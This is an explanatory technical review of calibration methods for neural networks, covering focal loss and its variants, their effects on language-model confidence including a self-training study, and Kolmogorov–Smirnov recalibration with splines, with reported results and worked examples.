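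The striking ResNet-110 result depends on a very poor score for cross-entropy. Liang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Network through Euclidean Distance*, later ran a similar comparison using the same public code. Their ResNet-110 scored 0.776 with cross-entropy and 0.901 with focal loss, but their ResNet-50 scored slightly higher with cross-entropy (0.915) than with focal loss (0.907). The score for one design and one loss can differ by 0.16 between two papers, so the size of the gain from focal loss is very uncertain. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial noise, Mukhoti and colleagues found smaller but more even gains, from 0.775 to 0.851 for ResNet-110 and from 0.811 to 0.871 for the Wide-ResNet.

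### Choosing γ

The simplest way to set γ is to train several models with different values and keep the one that does best on held-out data. This takes a lot of compute, and it applies the same γ to every example.

Mukhoti and colleagues instead vary γ with p, the probability the model currently gives to the correct answer. They wanted the gradient to be stronger than that of cross-entropy when p is below about 0.25, and weaker when it is above. The two gradients are equal when g(p, γ) = 1, which gives a γ of about 5 at p = 0.2 and about 3 at p = 0.25. Their schedule therefore uses γ = 5 when p is below 0.2 and γ = 3 otherwise. It adjusts to how well the model fits each training example, but doesn't measure whether the model is overconfident on new ones.

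In *AdaFocal*, Ghosh, Schaaf and Gormley (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with several values of γ and sorted held-out images into 15 bins by confidence. A γ of 4 gave the lowest ECE overall, but no value was best in every bin. The network was still overconfident in the lowest bin at γ = 3, but already underconfident in a middle bin at γ = 4.

Their method, AdaFocal, keeps a separate γ for each bin and updates it after every pass through the training data:

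new γ = old γ × exp(confidence − accuracy)

The confidence and accuracy come from held-out images in that bin. If the average confidence is 85% and the accuracy is 75%, γ is multiplied by e^0.1, an increase of about 10%. If the gap stays the same for ten passes, γ grows 2.7-fold. When the network is underconfident, γ shrinks.

A network may be underconfident even at γ = 0, so AdaFocal switches to an inverse focal loss, −(1 + p)^γ ln p, once γ falls below 0.2. This loss gives confident examples more weight than cross-entropy does. AdaFocal also caps γ at 20 to keep it from exploding.

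The switch was needed on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 trained there with cross-entropy was slightly underconfident, with an ECE of only 2.93%. The sample-dependent schedule made the model far more underconfident and raised its ECE to 16.77%. The cancellation account would predict this increase, because there was no overconfidence for focal loss to offset. AdaFocal achieved an ECE of 1.87%, but cross-entropy with temperature scaling did better, at 1.50%. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025) reports that focal loss also gave worse calibration than an uncorrected baseline on a version of CIFAR-100. It attributes focal loss's uneven results to differences in model architecture.

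AdaFocal had the lowest ECE in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset before temperature scaling, and in 12 after it. Thirteen of the 15 combinations were for image classification. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 had an ECE of 1.36% with AdaFocal and 5.64% with the sample-dependent schedule.

Komisarenko and Kull could not reproduce results this good, even after corresponding with the AdaFocal team. When they trained the same network with AdaFocal, its ECE was 2.96% after temperature scaling, almost the same as the 3.01% they got with cross-entropy. They suspect small differences in training settings, such as the exact weight decay. If AdaFocal is that sensitive, it would be hard to rely on. It also needs labelled held-out data throughout training, whereas temperature scaling needs it only once.

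### Adding a proper term

Another proposal keeps γ fixed and adds a proper loss to pull the probabilities back towards their true values. Liang and colleagues call theirs focal calibration loss:

FCL = FL + λ Σ_k (p_k − y_k)²

Here y_k is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, so the added term is a form of the Brier score, and λ sets its weight. The term is meant to correct focal loss's bias while keeping its emphasis on hard examples.

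Liang and colleagues state that the combined loss is strictly proper for any λ above zero, but the two-outcome example contradicts this. With a true probability of 0.8, γ = 2 and λ = 0.5, the expected loss is lowest at a prediction of about 0.67, compared with 0.63 for focal loss alone. The minimum cannot be at 0.8, because the added term is flat there and the focal term is not. A larger λ moves the minimum closer to 0.8, but it reaches 0.8 only in the limit where the focal term becomes negligible. The closed-form correction removes the bias exactly, without a second setting to tune.

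Correcting the underconfidence only partly could still be useful, since some underconfidence helps a network that overfits. Liang and colleagues found that, before temperature scaling, the new loss gave lower ECE than the sample-dependent schedule for every image classifier they trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 11.02% to 4.19%. On some other tasks the new loss did much worse, raising ECE from 1.61% to 10.22% on Tiny-ImageNet and from 6.92% to 15.35% for the small text model that classifies news articles. Temperature scaling removed most of these differences. The new loss was then slightly better, with an ECE of 1.35% against 1.61% on Tiny-ImageNet and 1.54% against 2.19% on the news articles. The experiments used a single random seed, so gaps this small could be due to chance.

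## Does focal loss calibrate language models?

The image classifiers in the focal loss experiments choose among at most 1,000 classes, with one recorded label per image, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and several are often acceptable. *MiLe Loss* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "I like playing", which could continue with "basketball", "football" or "golf", so a model might reasonably give "basketball" a probability of only 0.18. If the training text continues with "basketball", focal loss weights it as a hard example, even though the model has made no mistake.

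Focal loss distorts probabilities when similar inputs have different answers, which is uncommon with photographs but normal in text. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory also predicts that training with a loss other than cross-entropy may leave a base model poorly calibrated.

Another problem is that focal loss softens the probabilities of tokens, while calibration concerns answers. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France could start its reply with either "Paris" or "It's". Softening brings the probabilities of these two openings closer together, even though the model's uncertainty is only about wording. The effect also compounds over longer answers. If five tokens each have a probability of 0.9, their product is 0.59, and softening each one to 0.8 lowers the product to 0.33. Experiments are needed to show whether these changes make confidence in the answer more accurate.

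### Text classifiers and confidence predictors

In *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022) made an early recommendation to use focal loss with pretrained language models. They tested encoders such as BERT, which convert text into numbers for a classifier instead of writing text. The models had to judge whether a review is positive, decide how two sentences are logically related, and pick the most plausible of four continuations. For each task, they also tested the models on a second dataset from another domain, such as restaurant reviews after training on film reviews.

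Xiao and colleagues compared five encoders but tested different losses on only one, the smaller version of BERT, which has 109 million parameters. The losses were cross-entropy, the Brier score, label smoothing, a penalty on calibration error, and focal loss with Mukhoti and colleagues' sample-dependent γ. Focal loss, label smoothing and the penalty gave better calibration than cross-entropy and the Brier score. Xiao and colleagues show the ECE of each loss in a chart, not a table, and describe focal loss's ECE as "competitively low" rather than the lowest.

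They preferred focal loss because it was also best at making the model less confident on texts from the other domain. They measured this by the share of familiar texts that a confidence threshold would wrongly flag if it were set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. This share was still fairly high for reviews and sentence pairs, probably because the models also did well on the new domains.

Xiao and colleagues also recommend temperature scaling, but they tested it separately, on models fine-tuned with cross-entropy. Temperature scaling removes most of focal loss's advantage on image classifiers, and their experiments do not show whether it does the same for their language models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, still repeats that both methods may be helpful, apparently based on this study, which it describes as an analysis of large language models. But using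 BERT to classify text into two to four labels does not involve the difficulties of choosing among thousands of tokens.

Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on LLM Calibration*, used focal loss with larger models without changing how those models write. They collected answers from 12 language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and trained a small BERT model to predict whether each answer was right. The loss then applies directly to confidence in an answer, which is either right or wrong. Across four question-answering datasets and four styles of prompt, focal loss beat ordinary cross-entropy in most settings. However, cross-entropy won more often when one BERT model judged the answers of several large models together.

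For Gemma 2 27B on one dataset of factual questions, most of the improvement in calibration came from training the BERT predictor at all, and the choice of loss made a smaller and less consistent difference. With a prompt that also asked for a stated confidence, the model's own answer probabilities had an ECE of 0.445, while the predictor had an ECE of 0.066 with cross-entropy and 0.038 with focal loss. After temperature scaling, the predictor's errors were 0.068 and 0.038, so the gap between the losses remained. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, cross-entropy was slightly better, at 0.046 against 0.051 for focal loss.

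### A test on a model trained on its own answers

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on a model that generates text. It studies self-training, in which a model is trained on its own answers. Developers sometimes do this to avoid the cost of human-written answers, and it can also happen by accident when training data from the web contains text by earlier models. The usual worry is that each round makes the model more confident in the answers it already tends to give.

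They started with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and turned off its step-by-step reasoning. In each round, the model answered the same 3,000 trivia and factual questions, and they fine-tuned it on its answers, right or wrong. The standard version used cross-entropy and trained on the answers twice. After five rounds, they tested the model on 600 multiple-choice questions outside the training set. They repeated the main comparisons with three random seeds.

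They measured confidence from the probabilities of the four answer letters. Models often favour a particular letter whatever the question, so they first subtracted each letter's average score across the test. They also kept the scores unrounded, because the original model gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 0.999999 on 283 of the 600 questions. If rounding had turned these into ties, any method that softened the model's probabilities would have separated them and could have appeared to improve the model's ranking.

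### Why raw calibration error rewards softening

The original model's average confidence was 96.3%, but it answered only 57.3% of the questions correctly, so nearly all of its ECE of 0.391 came from overconfidence. A new loss that lowered every confidence by 20 percentage points would reduce the ECE by about 0.20 without helping users tell right answers from wrong ones. Subtracting a constant from every confidence after training could have achieved the same result.

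Sumit and colleagues dealt with this by calibrating the original model before measuring change. They fitted a temperature on a random half of the questions, which reduced the ECE on the other half to 0.074. The temperature averaged 10.5, far above the 2 to 2.5 typical of image classifiers trained with cross-entropy. After five rounds of self-training, they applied the same temperature to the new model and subtracted its accuracy from its average confidence, a difference they call drift. Drift is positive if training has made the model overconfident and negative if it has made it underconfident. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results.

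The two ways of measuring can lead to opposite conclusions. With focal loss at γ = 3 (one seed), raw ECE fell by 0.117, the largest improvement among the 19 versions of the experiment. Measured from the calibrated start, the same model drifted the most, with confidence 20 percentage points below its accuracy.

### Better ranking, but underconfidence

The table shows the eight versions run with three seeds. The original model had an AUROC of 0.711. The fourth column gives the ECE with the temperature fitted at the start, and the last column gives it after a correction called entropy matching.

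| Training | AUROC | Drift | ECE, old temperature | ECE, entropy matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, two passes | 0.704 | +0.049 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Cross-entropy, half the answers | 0.721 | −0.003 | 0.083 | 0.082 |
| Cross-entropy, one pass | 0.727 | −0.017 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 0.714 | −0.019 | 0.092 | 0.088 |
| Cross-entropy with an entropy bonus | 0.715 | 0.000 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
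| Focal loss | 0.742 | −0.132 | 0.147 | 0.094 |
| Two sampled answers per question | 0.742 | −0.069 | 0.112 | 0.089 |
| Half reference answers | 0.720 | −0.190 | 0.192 | 0.074 |

Accuracy stayed between 56% and 57% in every case, so the differences lie in the models' confidence. Cross-entropy made the model somewhat overconfident. Focal loss raised AUROC from 0.704 to 0.742 but left the model 13 points underconfident. Its ECE with the old temperature was the second worst in the table.

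Ranking improved most clearly among the most confident answers. In the top fifth by confidence, the original model was right 86.7% of the time, compared with 80.0% after self-training with cross-entropy and 90.8% with focal loss. Someone who acted only on these answers would encounter about half as many errors with focal loss as with cross-entropy.

Focal loss itself may explain only part of this improvement. It greatly weakens the gradient for tokens the model already predicts confidently, so the model learns less from each answer. Training less with ordinary cross-entropy also helped, giving an AUROC of 0.721 when the model saw half of the answers twice and 0.727 when it saw all of them once. The gap of 0.022 between focal loss and the half-data version could be due to chance (p = 0.127), and Sumit and colleagues acknowledge that three seeds are too few to tell whether the benefit comes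 from focal loss itself or from learning less.

### Entropy matching

Since the focal model's confidence was too low throughout, a new temperature should correct most of the error. Fitting one normally takes questions with known answers. Entropy matching needs them only once, for the original model:

1. Calibrate the original model with labelled questions, and compute the average entropy of its answer probabilities.
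2. After each round of training, run the new model on questions without labels.
3. Choose the temperature at which the new model's average entropy equals the original's.

Entropy matching reduced the focal-loss model's ECE from 0.147 to 0.094, almost as low as the 0.091 from fitting a new temperature to the correct answers. It came within 0.01 of the labelled fit for every version except the one trained with label smoothing, where entropy matching gave 0.102 and the labelled fit gave 0.081, possibly because label smoothing changes the shape of the probabilities in a way that one temperature cannot reverse. Entropy matching also reduced the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on reference answers from 0.247 to 0.057, but focal loss was not tested at that size.

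Entropy matching assumes that the model should be as uncertain after training as it was before. This was reasonable here because accuracy hardly changed. If training made a model much more accurate, the method would tend to keep its confidence too low. The self-training loop had no outside source of correct answers, so it could not test that case.

### Why focal loss keeps softening a self-trained model

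Self-training with cross-entropy does not have to make a model more confident. If the training answers are exact samples from the model's own distribution, the expected gradient is zero:

Σ_y p(y) ∇ln p(y) = ∇ Σ_y p(y) = 0

The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The samples already match the model's predictions, so the average update from training on them is zero. Sumit and colleagues traced the overconfidence to two departures from this ideal. The standard loop fitted each sampled answer twice, and it left out the least likely tokens when sampling. When they removed both, the average entropy of the model's tokens stayed flat, at 0.292 in the first round and 0.296 in the last, whereas in the standard loop it fell from 0.293 to 0.117.

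With focal loss, the expected gradient is generally not zero even for exact samples from the model, because the terms in the sum are weighted differently and no longer cancel. If the model gives one of two tokens an 80% probability and then trains on its own samples, the expected focal loss at γ = 2 is lowest when that probability is 63%. If the model reached 63% and then trained on new samples of its own, the minimum would move to 55%. A short round of fine-tuning moves the model much less, but always in the same direction.

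The results also confirm that token probabilities and confidence in answers can change independently. The model trained with focal loss kept about 97% of its token entropy from one round to the next, compared with 80% for cross-entropy, but its confidence in multiple-choice answers ended far below its accuracy. Even the version whose token entropy stayed completely flat, run with only one seed, finished 7 points underconfident.

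### Focal loss for other purposes

Sumit and colleagues took their focal loss from *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper on preventing model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that can occur when models train repeatedly on text written by models. *ForTIFAI*'s main proposal, truncated cross-entropy, ignores every token to which the model gives more than a 90% probability. Focal loss applies the same idea gradually, giving a token less weight as the model's probability for it rises.

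They trained two models with about a billion parameters each through six stages, each time replacing the earlier text with generated text and adding some new human writing. Their main test checked whether a model gave a true continuation of a passage a higher probability than a false one. They measured how long each model took to fall below 75% on the oldest material. Focal loss extended this time by a factor of more than 1.5, and truncated cross-entropy by more than 2.3. On the full test after the last stage, however, the Llama model trained on Wikipedia text scored 72.4% with focal loss, 71.4% with truncated cross-entropy and 69.2% with ordinary cross-entropy.

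Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues attribute model collapse to overconfidence, and show that a fine-tuned model gives unusually high probabilities to its own text. They did not compare the model's confidence with its accuracy. Sumit and colleagues did, and found that truncated cross-entropy largely prevented drift but did not clearly improve ranking, while focal loss improved ranking but did not prevent most of the drift. A method that delays collapse may therefore still leave a model badly calibrated.

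Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) also aim for variety in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on example instructions and responses, and measured how much the wording of different responses to the same prompt overlapped. For OLMo-2-13B on short creative prompts, the overlap score was 13.9 before fine-tuning, 45.0 after fine-tuning with cross-entropy and 29.0 with focal loss. Another language model gave the responses almost the same quality rating after either loss (4.3 and 4.2 out of 5).

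Their own loss, TOFU, increased variety further, with an overlap score of 21.3. It combines the focal weighting with a temperature below 1, which sharpens the probabilities before the loss is computed. If training minimized this loss fully, the sharpened probabilities would fit the data, so the model's actual probabilities would be too flat. With a temperature of 0.7, for example, a token with a true probability of 80% against one alternative would get about 73%, and the focal weighting would flatten this further. Short fine-tuning does not reach the minimum, but it could still push the model in this direction, so a model trained with TOFU may need recalibration.

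Klypa and Cherednichenko did not measure calibration, and greater variety could improve or worsen it. Variety affects a method that groups samples by meaning only when the answers differ, not just their wording. On grade-school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with TOFU solved 88.0% of problems in at least one of several attempts, up from 81.7% with cross-entropy. However, its average attempt was right only 46.8% of the time, down from 60.1%. Agreement among the samples would probably fall too, but it might not fall by the amount needed to match accuracy.

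In *Beyond Accuracy Optimization*, an earlier experiment aimed at improving accuracy, Rege Cambrin, Gallipoli and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned five models of 3 to 7 billion parameters with a mixture of cross-entropy and focal loss. On average, adding focal loss raised the share of exactly correct answers from 47.4% to 71.7% on a test of choosing plausible continuations, but the share fell slightly on grade-school mathematics, from 15.8% to 15.4%. They did not report how confident the models were in these answers.

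Focal loss has also been tried in pretraining. Su and colleagues trained models of 468 million, 1.2 billion and 6.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using γ = 1. Without examples in the prompt, average accuracy on eight common-sense tests was slightly higher with focal loss for the two smaller models (49.5% against 49.1%, and 52.7% against 51.7%). For the largest model, both losses gave 57.6%.

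Their closest test of the probabilities' quality used their own alternative, MiLe loss, which gives more weight to tokens when the model's whole distribution is spread out. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average cross-entropy, on held-out text. Perplexity was 5.47 with ordinary cross-entropy, 5.49 with MiLe loss at γ = 1 and 6.32 at γ = 5. Strong reweighting therefore made the token probabilities fit real text less well, but perplexity alone cannot show how much of this was miscalibration. They did not report these perplexities for focal loss.

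No published controlled experiment appears to compare how well calibrated models are after pretraining with focal loss and with cross-entropy. Nakkiran and colleagues' prediction that another loss could break a base model's calibration therefore remains untested for focal loss. The experiment by Sumit and colleagues may be the only such comparison for fine-tuning a model that writes text.

### Focal loss as a ranking aid

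Focal loss could be useful even if it leaves a language model underconfident. Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking, so it would make sense to choose the loss that ranks answers best and recalibrate afterwards. Sumit and colleagues recommend this, and their results give it some support. After correction by entropy matching, AUROC was still higher with focal loss (0.750) than with cross-entropy (0.699). ECE was about the same, at 0.094 with focal loss and 0.090 with cross-entropy.

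The theory of focal loss gives less support for the improvement in ranking. With two possible answers, the probabilities that minimize focal loss and those that minimize cross-entropy both rank questions in the same order as the true probabilities. The improvement must therefore arise before training reaches a minimum, perhaps because the model fits its own confident answers less closely. If so, other ways of limiting that fit might work as well. Training on two different sampled answers per question gave the same AUROC as focal loss and about half the drift, but required more generated text. Raising γ to 3 made the underconfidence worse and left AUROC at 0.743.

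Recalibration also has to suit how people will read the model's confidence. Sumit and colleagues fitted their temperatures to the letters of multiple-choice answers. They did not test whether the same correction works for free-form answers, where softening the token probabilities affects the probability of a particular wording as well as the choice of answer. The case for focal loss as a ranking aid currently rests on one small model, 600 questions and training without outside feedback. Focal loss is reasonable to try alongside a shorter run with cross-entropy, provided developers recalibrate both models before comparing them.

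## How does Kolmogorov–Smirnov recalibration work, and can it be used on language models?

Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) recalibration corrects a trained model's confidence by measuring how accurate the model is at each confidence level. Like temperature scaling, it happens after training and leaves the weights unchanged, so it is not a training loss. It fits a curve instead of the single number used in temperature scaling, so it can raise some confidences while lowering others. Published tests appear to cover only image classifiers.

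### The KS test and the KS calibration error

The KS test, which dates from the 1930s, checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution. For each value, it calculates the share of each set that is at or below that value. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. For example, if 60% of the people in one town and 45% in another are no taller than 170 cm, and the shares differ by less at every other height, the statistic is 0.15. Comparing histograms instead would require choosing a bar width, which would affect the result.

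Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Neural Networks Using Splines*, adapted the test to calibration. They sort a model's N answers from lowest to highest confidence and keep two running totals, one of confidence and one of right answers, both divided by N. The KS error is the largest gap between the totals:

KS = max_i | (1/N) Σ_{j≤i} (y_j − c_j) |

Here c_j is the confidence in answer j, and y_j is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Five answers are enough to show the calculation:

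| Confidence | Outcome | Running confidence | Running accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | right | 0.12 | 0.20 | +0.08 |
| 0.7 | wrong | 0.26 | 0.20 | −0.06 |
| 0.8 | right | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| 0.9 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 1.0 | right | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 |

The KS error is the largest gap, 0.20. The ECE of the same answers depends on the bins. With one bin per answer, the differences between confidence and outcome are 0.4, 0.7, 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which average 0.44. With a single bin for all five, the ECE is the difference between average confidence (0.80) and accuracy (0.60), or 0.20. The 0.44 comes mostly from using such small bins. Even if each confidence were the true probability of being right, the ECE with one bin per answer would average 0.28 by chance alone.

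The last gap in the table is always accuracy minus average confidence, so the KS error is at least as large as the single-bin ECE. Like ECE, the KS error does not measure discrimination.

### When opposite errors cancel

If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, or underconfident at every level, the gap keeps growing and is largest at the end. The KS error then equals the average distance between confidence and true accuracy, which expected calibration error (ECE) estimates with bins. For example, Gupta and colleagues reported a KS error of 18.481% and an ECE of 18.480% for a 110-layer classifier on CIFAR-100 before any correction.

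The ECE and the KS error differ when a model is overconfident in some ranges and underconfident in others. Suppose a model gives half its answers 60% confidence and gets 70% of them right. It gives the other half 90% confidence and gets 80% right. Confidence is off by 10 points in both halves, so the ECE is 0.10. But the running gap rises to 0.05 over the first half and falls back to zero over the second, so the KS error is only 0.05. If ten equal groups of answers alternated between 10 points too low and 10 points too high, the KS error would be 0.01.

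*Cumulative differences between paired samples* (2023) reports this weakness in one example, where oscillating differences made the summary numbers less effective. A related measure, the Kuiper statistic, is the highest point of the running gap minus the lowest, counting the starting value of zero. This equals the largest total error over any unbroken run of answers. In the five-answer example it is 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28, from the run that starts at the second answer. The Kuiper statistic helps less with the model that uses only 60% and 90%, where it is still 0.05.

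Plotting the running gap shows where confidence and accuracy differ, which a single number can hide. *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values* (2020) recommends such plots because their slope over any stretch of answers is the accuracy minus the average confidence. Over the last three answers in the table, for instance, the gap moves from −0.06 to −0.20 while the position advances by three fifths, so the slope is −0.23. This matches those answers' 67% accuracy minus their 90% average confidence.

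### How much error chance alone produces

Cancellation can make the KS error misleadingly small, but with enough data it cannot hide miscalibration completely. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) proves that, as the number of answers grows, both the KS error and the Kuiper statistic tend to zero for a perfectly calibrated model and stay above zero for any other model.

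ECE doesn't have this guarantee if the bins become narrower while each still holds only a limited number of answers. If the true accuracy in a bin is 70%, for example, the accuracy measured from ten answers will be off by about 11 percentage points on average. Wider bins reduce this noise but can merge ranges of confidence where the model behaves differently. The KS error avoids this compromise because it doesn't use bins. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that avoiding arbitrary choices would be an advantage if regulators used calibration measures to check compliance.

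Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues also give the KS error that a perfectly calibrated model should expect on a large test. It is about

1.25 × √(Σ c_j(1 − c_j)) / N

which is never more than 0.63/√N. On 10,000 answers this is at most 0.006, and on 600 it is at most 0.026. A KS error below these values is therefore no evidence of miscalibration, and small differences between two methods at that level mean little.

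### From running totals to a corrected confidence

The correction uses the running total of right answers. Gupta and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Run the trained model on held-out examples with known answers, and sort them by confidence.
2. Plot the running accuracy against position in the sorted list, where 0 is the start and 1 is the end.
3. Fit a smooth curve to these points.
4. For a new answer, find where its confidence would fall in the sorted list, and take the slope of the curve there as the corrected confidence.

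The slope works because it measures how often nearby answers are right. Suppose an answer with 90% confidence would fall at position 600 among 1,000 held-out answers. Of the first 575 answers, 330 are right, and of the first 625, 365 are right, so 35 of the 50 answers in between are right. The running accuracy rises by 35/1,000, or 0.035, while the position advances by 50/1,000, or 0.05. The slope is therefore 0.7, and the corrected confidence is 70%.

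The general argument is short. Let s(t) be the confidence that a share t of all answers do not exceed, and let h(t) be the probability that an answer is right and has confidence of at most s(t). If f is the density of the confidences, the chain rule gives

h′(t) = P(right | confidence = s(t)) × f(s(t)) × s′(t)

The share of answers with confidence up to s(t) is t by definition. Differentiating that share gives f(s(t)) × s′(t) = 1, so the last two factors in the slope multiply to 1 and the slope equals the accuracy at that confidence.

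The smooth curve is a cubic spline, a chain of cubic polynomials that join smoothly at points called knots. Gupta and colleagues choose its height at each knot to minimize the squared distance from the running accuracy, not the KS error itself, though both use the same running totals. Standard linear algebra solves this directly, in less time than running the network once.

A spline can make corrections that a temperature cannot. For a question with two options, a temperature moves all confidences towards 50% or all of them away from it. A spline could correct the model that uses only 60% and 90% by raising 60% to 70% and lowering 90% to 80%.

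Too few knots smooth over real changes in accuracy and too many fit noise in the held-out data, so choosing the number of knots brings back some of the arbitrariness that the KS error was meant to remove. The basic fit also doesn't force the slope to rise with confidence or stay between 0 and 1. If the slope falls anywhere, the correction reverses the order of some answers and can change AUROC. Gupta and colleagues tested a version that keeps the slope between 0 and 1, but used the unconstrained fit for all their reported results.

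### Results on familiar images

Gupta and colleagues compared the spline with temperature scaling and three other corrections on 13 combinations of image classifier and dataset. They used 5,000 held-out images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 6,000 for SVHN and 25,000 for ImageNet, and the test images were always of the same kind as the held-out ones. The spline had a lower KS error than temperature scaling in 9 of the 13, but a lower ECE in only 6. All figures in the table are percentages.

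| Network and data | KS, uncorrected | KS, temperature | KS, spline | ECE, temperature | ECE, spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 18.48 | 1.49 | 0.58 | 2.43 | 1.87 |
| DenseNet-40, CIFAR-100 | 21.16 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.26 | 2.11 |
| DenseNet-161, ImageNet | 5.72 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 2.06 | 0.80 |

The two CIFAR-100 networks have similar accuracy, but the spline is better for ResNet-110 and temperature scaling is better for DenseNet-40. With 10,000 test images and about 70% accuracy, even a perfectly calibrated network would have an average KS error of up to 0.6% by chance. Both spline results are within that range, as is temperature scaling's 0.30% for DenseNet-40, but its 1.49% for ResNet-110 is clearly above it. By this measure, the spline removed a real error that temperature scaling left in ResNet-110, whereas DenseNet-40 had little error left to remove.

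The gains on ImageNet are more convincing because the spline beat temperature scaling on both measures for both networks tested there. The larger held-out set may have helped, since fitting a flexible curve takes more data than fitting a single temperature. But the Brier score of DenseNet-161's top answers improved only from 0.1185 to 0.1173. Most of that score depends on how well the network's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which recalibration barely changes.

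The ECE comparison also used 13 knots, while the KS comparison used 6, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between 9 wins and 6 wins comes from the measure and how much from the curve.

### Results on altered and unfamiliar images

Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023) later tested the same spline method in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*. They fitted the corrections on ordinary ImageNet photographs and applied them to other kinds of images. The table gives the ECE in percent for a 152-layer classifier.

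| Test images | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Spline |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs, set A | 9.50 | 4.44 | 4.53 |
| New photographs, set B | 6.23 | 2.73 | 1.80 |
| New photographs, set C | 4.31 | 1.68 | 1.34 |
| Black-and-white sketches | 24.63 | 15.79 | 19.64 |
| Artistic renditions | 17.86 | 10.48 | 13.11 |
| Photographs selected to fool a classifier | 50.85 | 42.63 | 45.36 |

The spline does about as well as temperature scaling or better on new photographs, but worse on images that differ more. Results were similar with artificial noise and blur. ECE at the mildest of five levels was 1.80% with the spline and 2.49% with temperature scaling, but at the most severe it was 11.05% and 7.72%. Any fitted correction assumes that accuracy at a given confidence stays the same on new data, and the spline follows the held-out data more closely.

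The pattern does not hold for every network. At the most severe level, a 50-layer ImageNet classifier had a lower ECE with the spline (11.5%) than with temperature scaling (16.0%). For a 20-layer classifier on CIFAR-10, the spline gave a higher ECE (33.8%) than temperature scaling (19.9%) or no correction (31.5%).

Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, also found mixed results with 12 image classifiers. Averaged over clean images and five levels of corruption, temperature scaling gave lower ECE for seven classifiers and the spline for five, including all three that had trained on very large image collections. One of those three, a vision transformer, was better calibrated with no correction than with either method. In a separate test of whether one classifier was less confident about objects from classes it had never learned, AUROC was 84.9% with temperature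 scaling and 83.7% with the spline.

Both groups improved the spline by adding information about the new images. Zou and colleagues fit a second spline on a sample chosen to have ten wrong answers for every right one, and blend it with the ordinary spline. They give the second spline more weight when the model's average confidence on the new images is lower. This cut the ECE on sketches from 19.6% to 6.9%, but the ECE was still 31.1% on the photographs selected to fool a classifier. Tomani and colleagues measure how far each image is from the training images in the network's internal representation, and use this distance to set a separate temperature for each image before applying the spline. This lowered the spline's average ECE for all 12 classifiers.

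### What a KS training loss would need

The KS error provides little training signal, although a developer could in principle add it to the training loss so that the model learns to be calibrated and doesn't need correction later.

Suppose the order of the five answers in the worked example is fixed, and the largest gap is the one after the last answer. This gap is negative because total confidence is too high. Lowering any of the five confidences by the same amount has the same effect on the gap, so the gradient would lower the 0.6 on a right answer as much as the 0.9 on a wrong one. A KS loss would therefore have to be combined with cross-entropy or another loss that rewards distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

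The order is not really fixed, because changing a confidence can move an answer past others in the list. In the running total up to some threshold t, an answer counts fully if its confidence is at most t and not at all otherwise. This all-or-nothing step has no slope except at the jump, where it is undefined. A smooth replacement is the sigmoid function,

1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − c)))

where k sets the sharpness. With k = 10, an answer whose confidence is 0.1 below the threshold counts as 0.73 of an answer. With k = 100, it counts as nearly 1, which is more faithful, but the slope there almost vanishes again.

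Taking the maximum also makes the gradient unsteady, because only the position with the largest gap affects the loss, and that position can jump from one batch of training examples to the next. A softer maximum that gives some weight to every large gap would make the gradient steadier.

Batches also have to be large. The formula for chance error gives a perfectly calibrated model a KS error of up to about 0.11 on a batch of 32 answers, so training would mostly fit noise. With 1,000 answers, the figure falls to 0.02. Finally, the answers should come from examples the model has not already learned, because if a network gets nearly all its training examples right, near-total confidence looks well calibrated on them.

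### Attempts in regression and survival analysis

The closest method to a KS training loss is for regression, where a model predicts a number. *Adjusting Regression Models for Conditional Uncertainty Calibration* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2024) works with prediction ranges that should contain the true value a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. Existing methods can guarantee this share on average, but the ranges may still miss the true value far too often for a small group.

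Gao and colleagues train the model to minimize its squared error plus a penalty. The penalty is the largest KS distance, across inputs, between the distribution of the model's errors for a single input and the distribution of its errors overall. To compute it, they replace the step function with a sigmoid, search for the maximum over a grid of thresholds, and use data kept apart from the main training set. Since real data rarely contains the same input many times, they also train a second model to generate plausible outcomes for each input.

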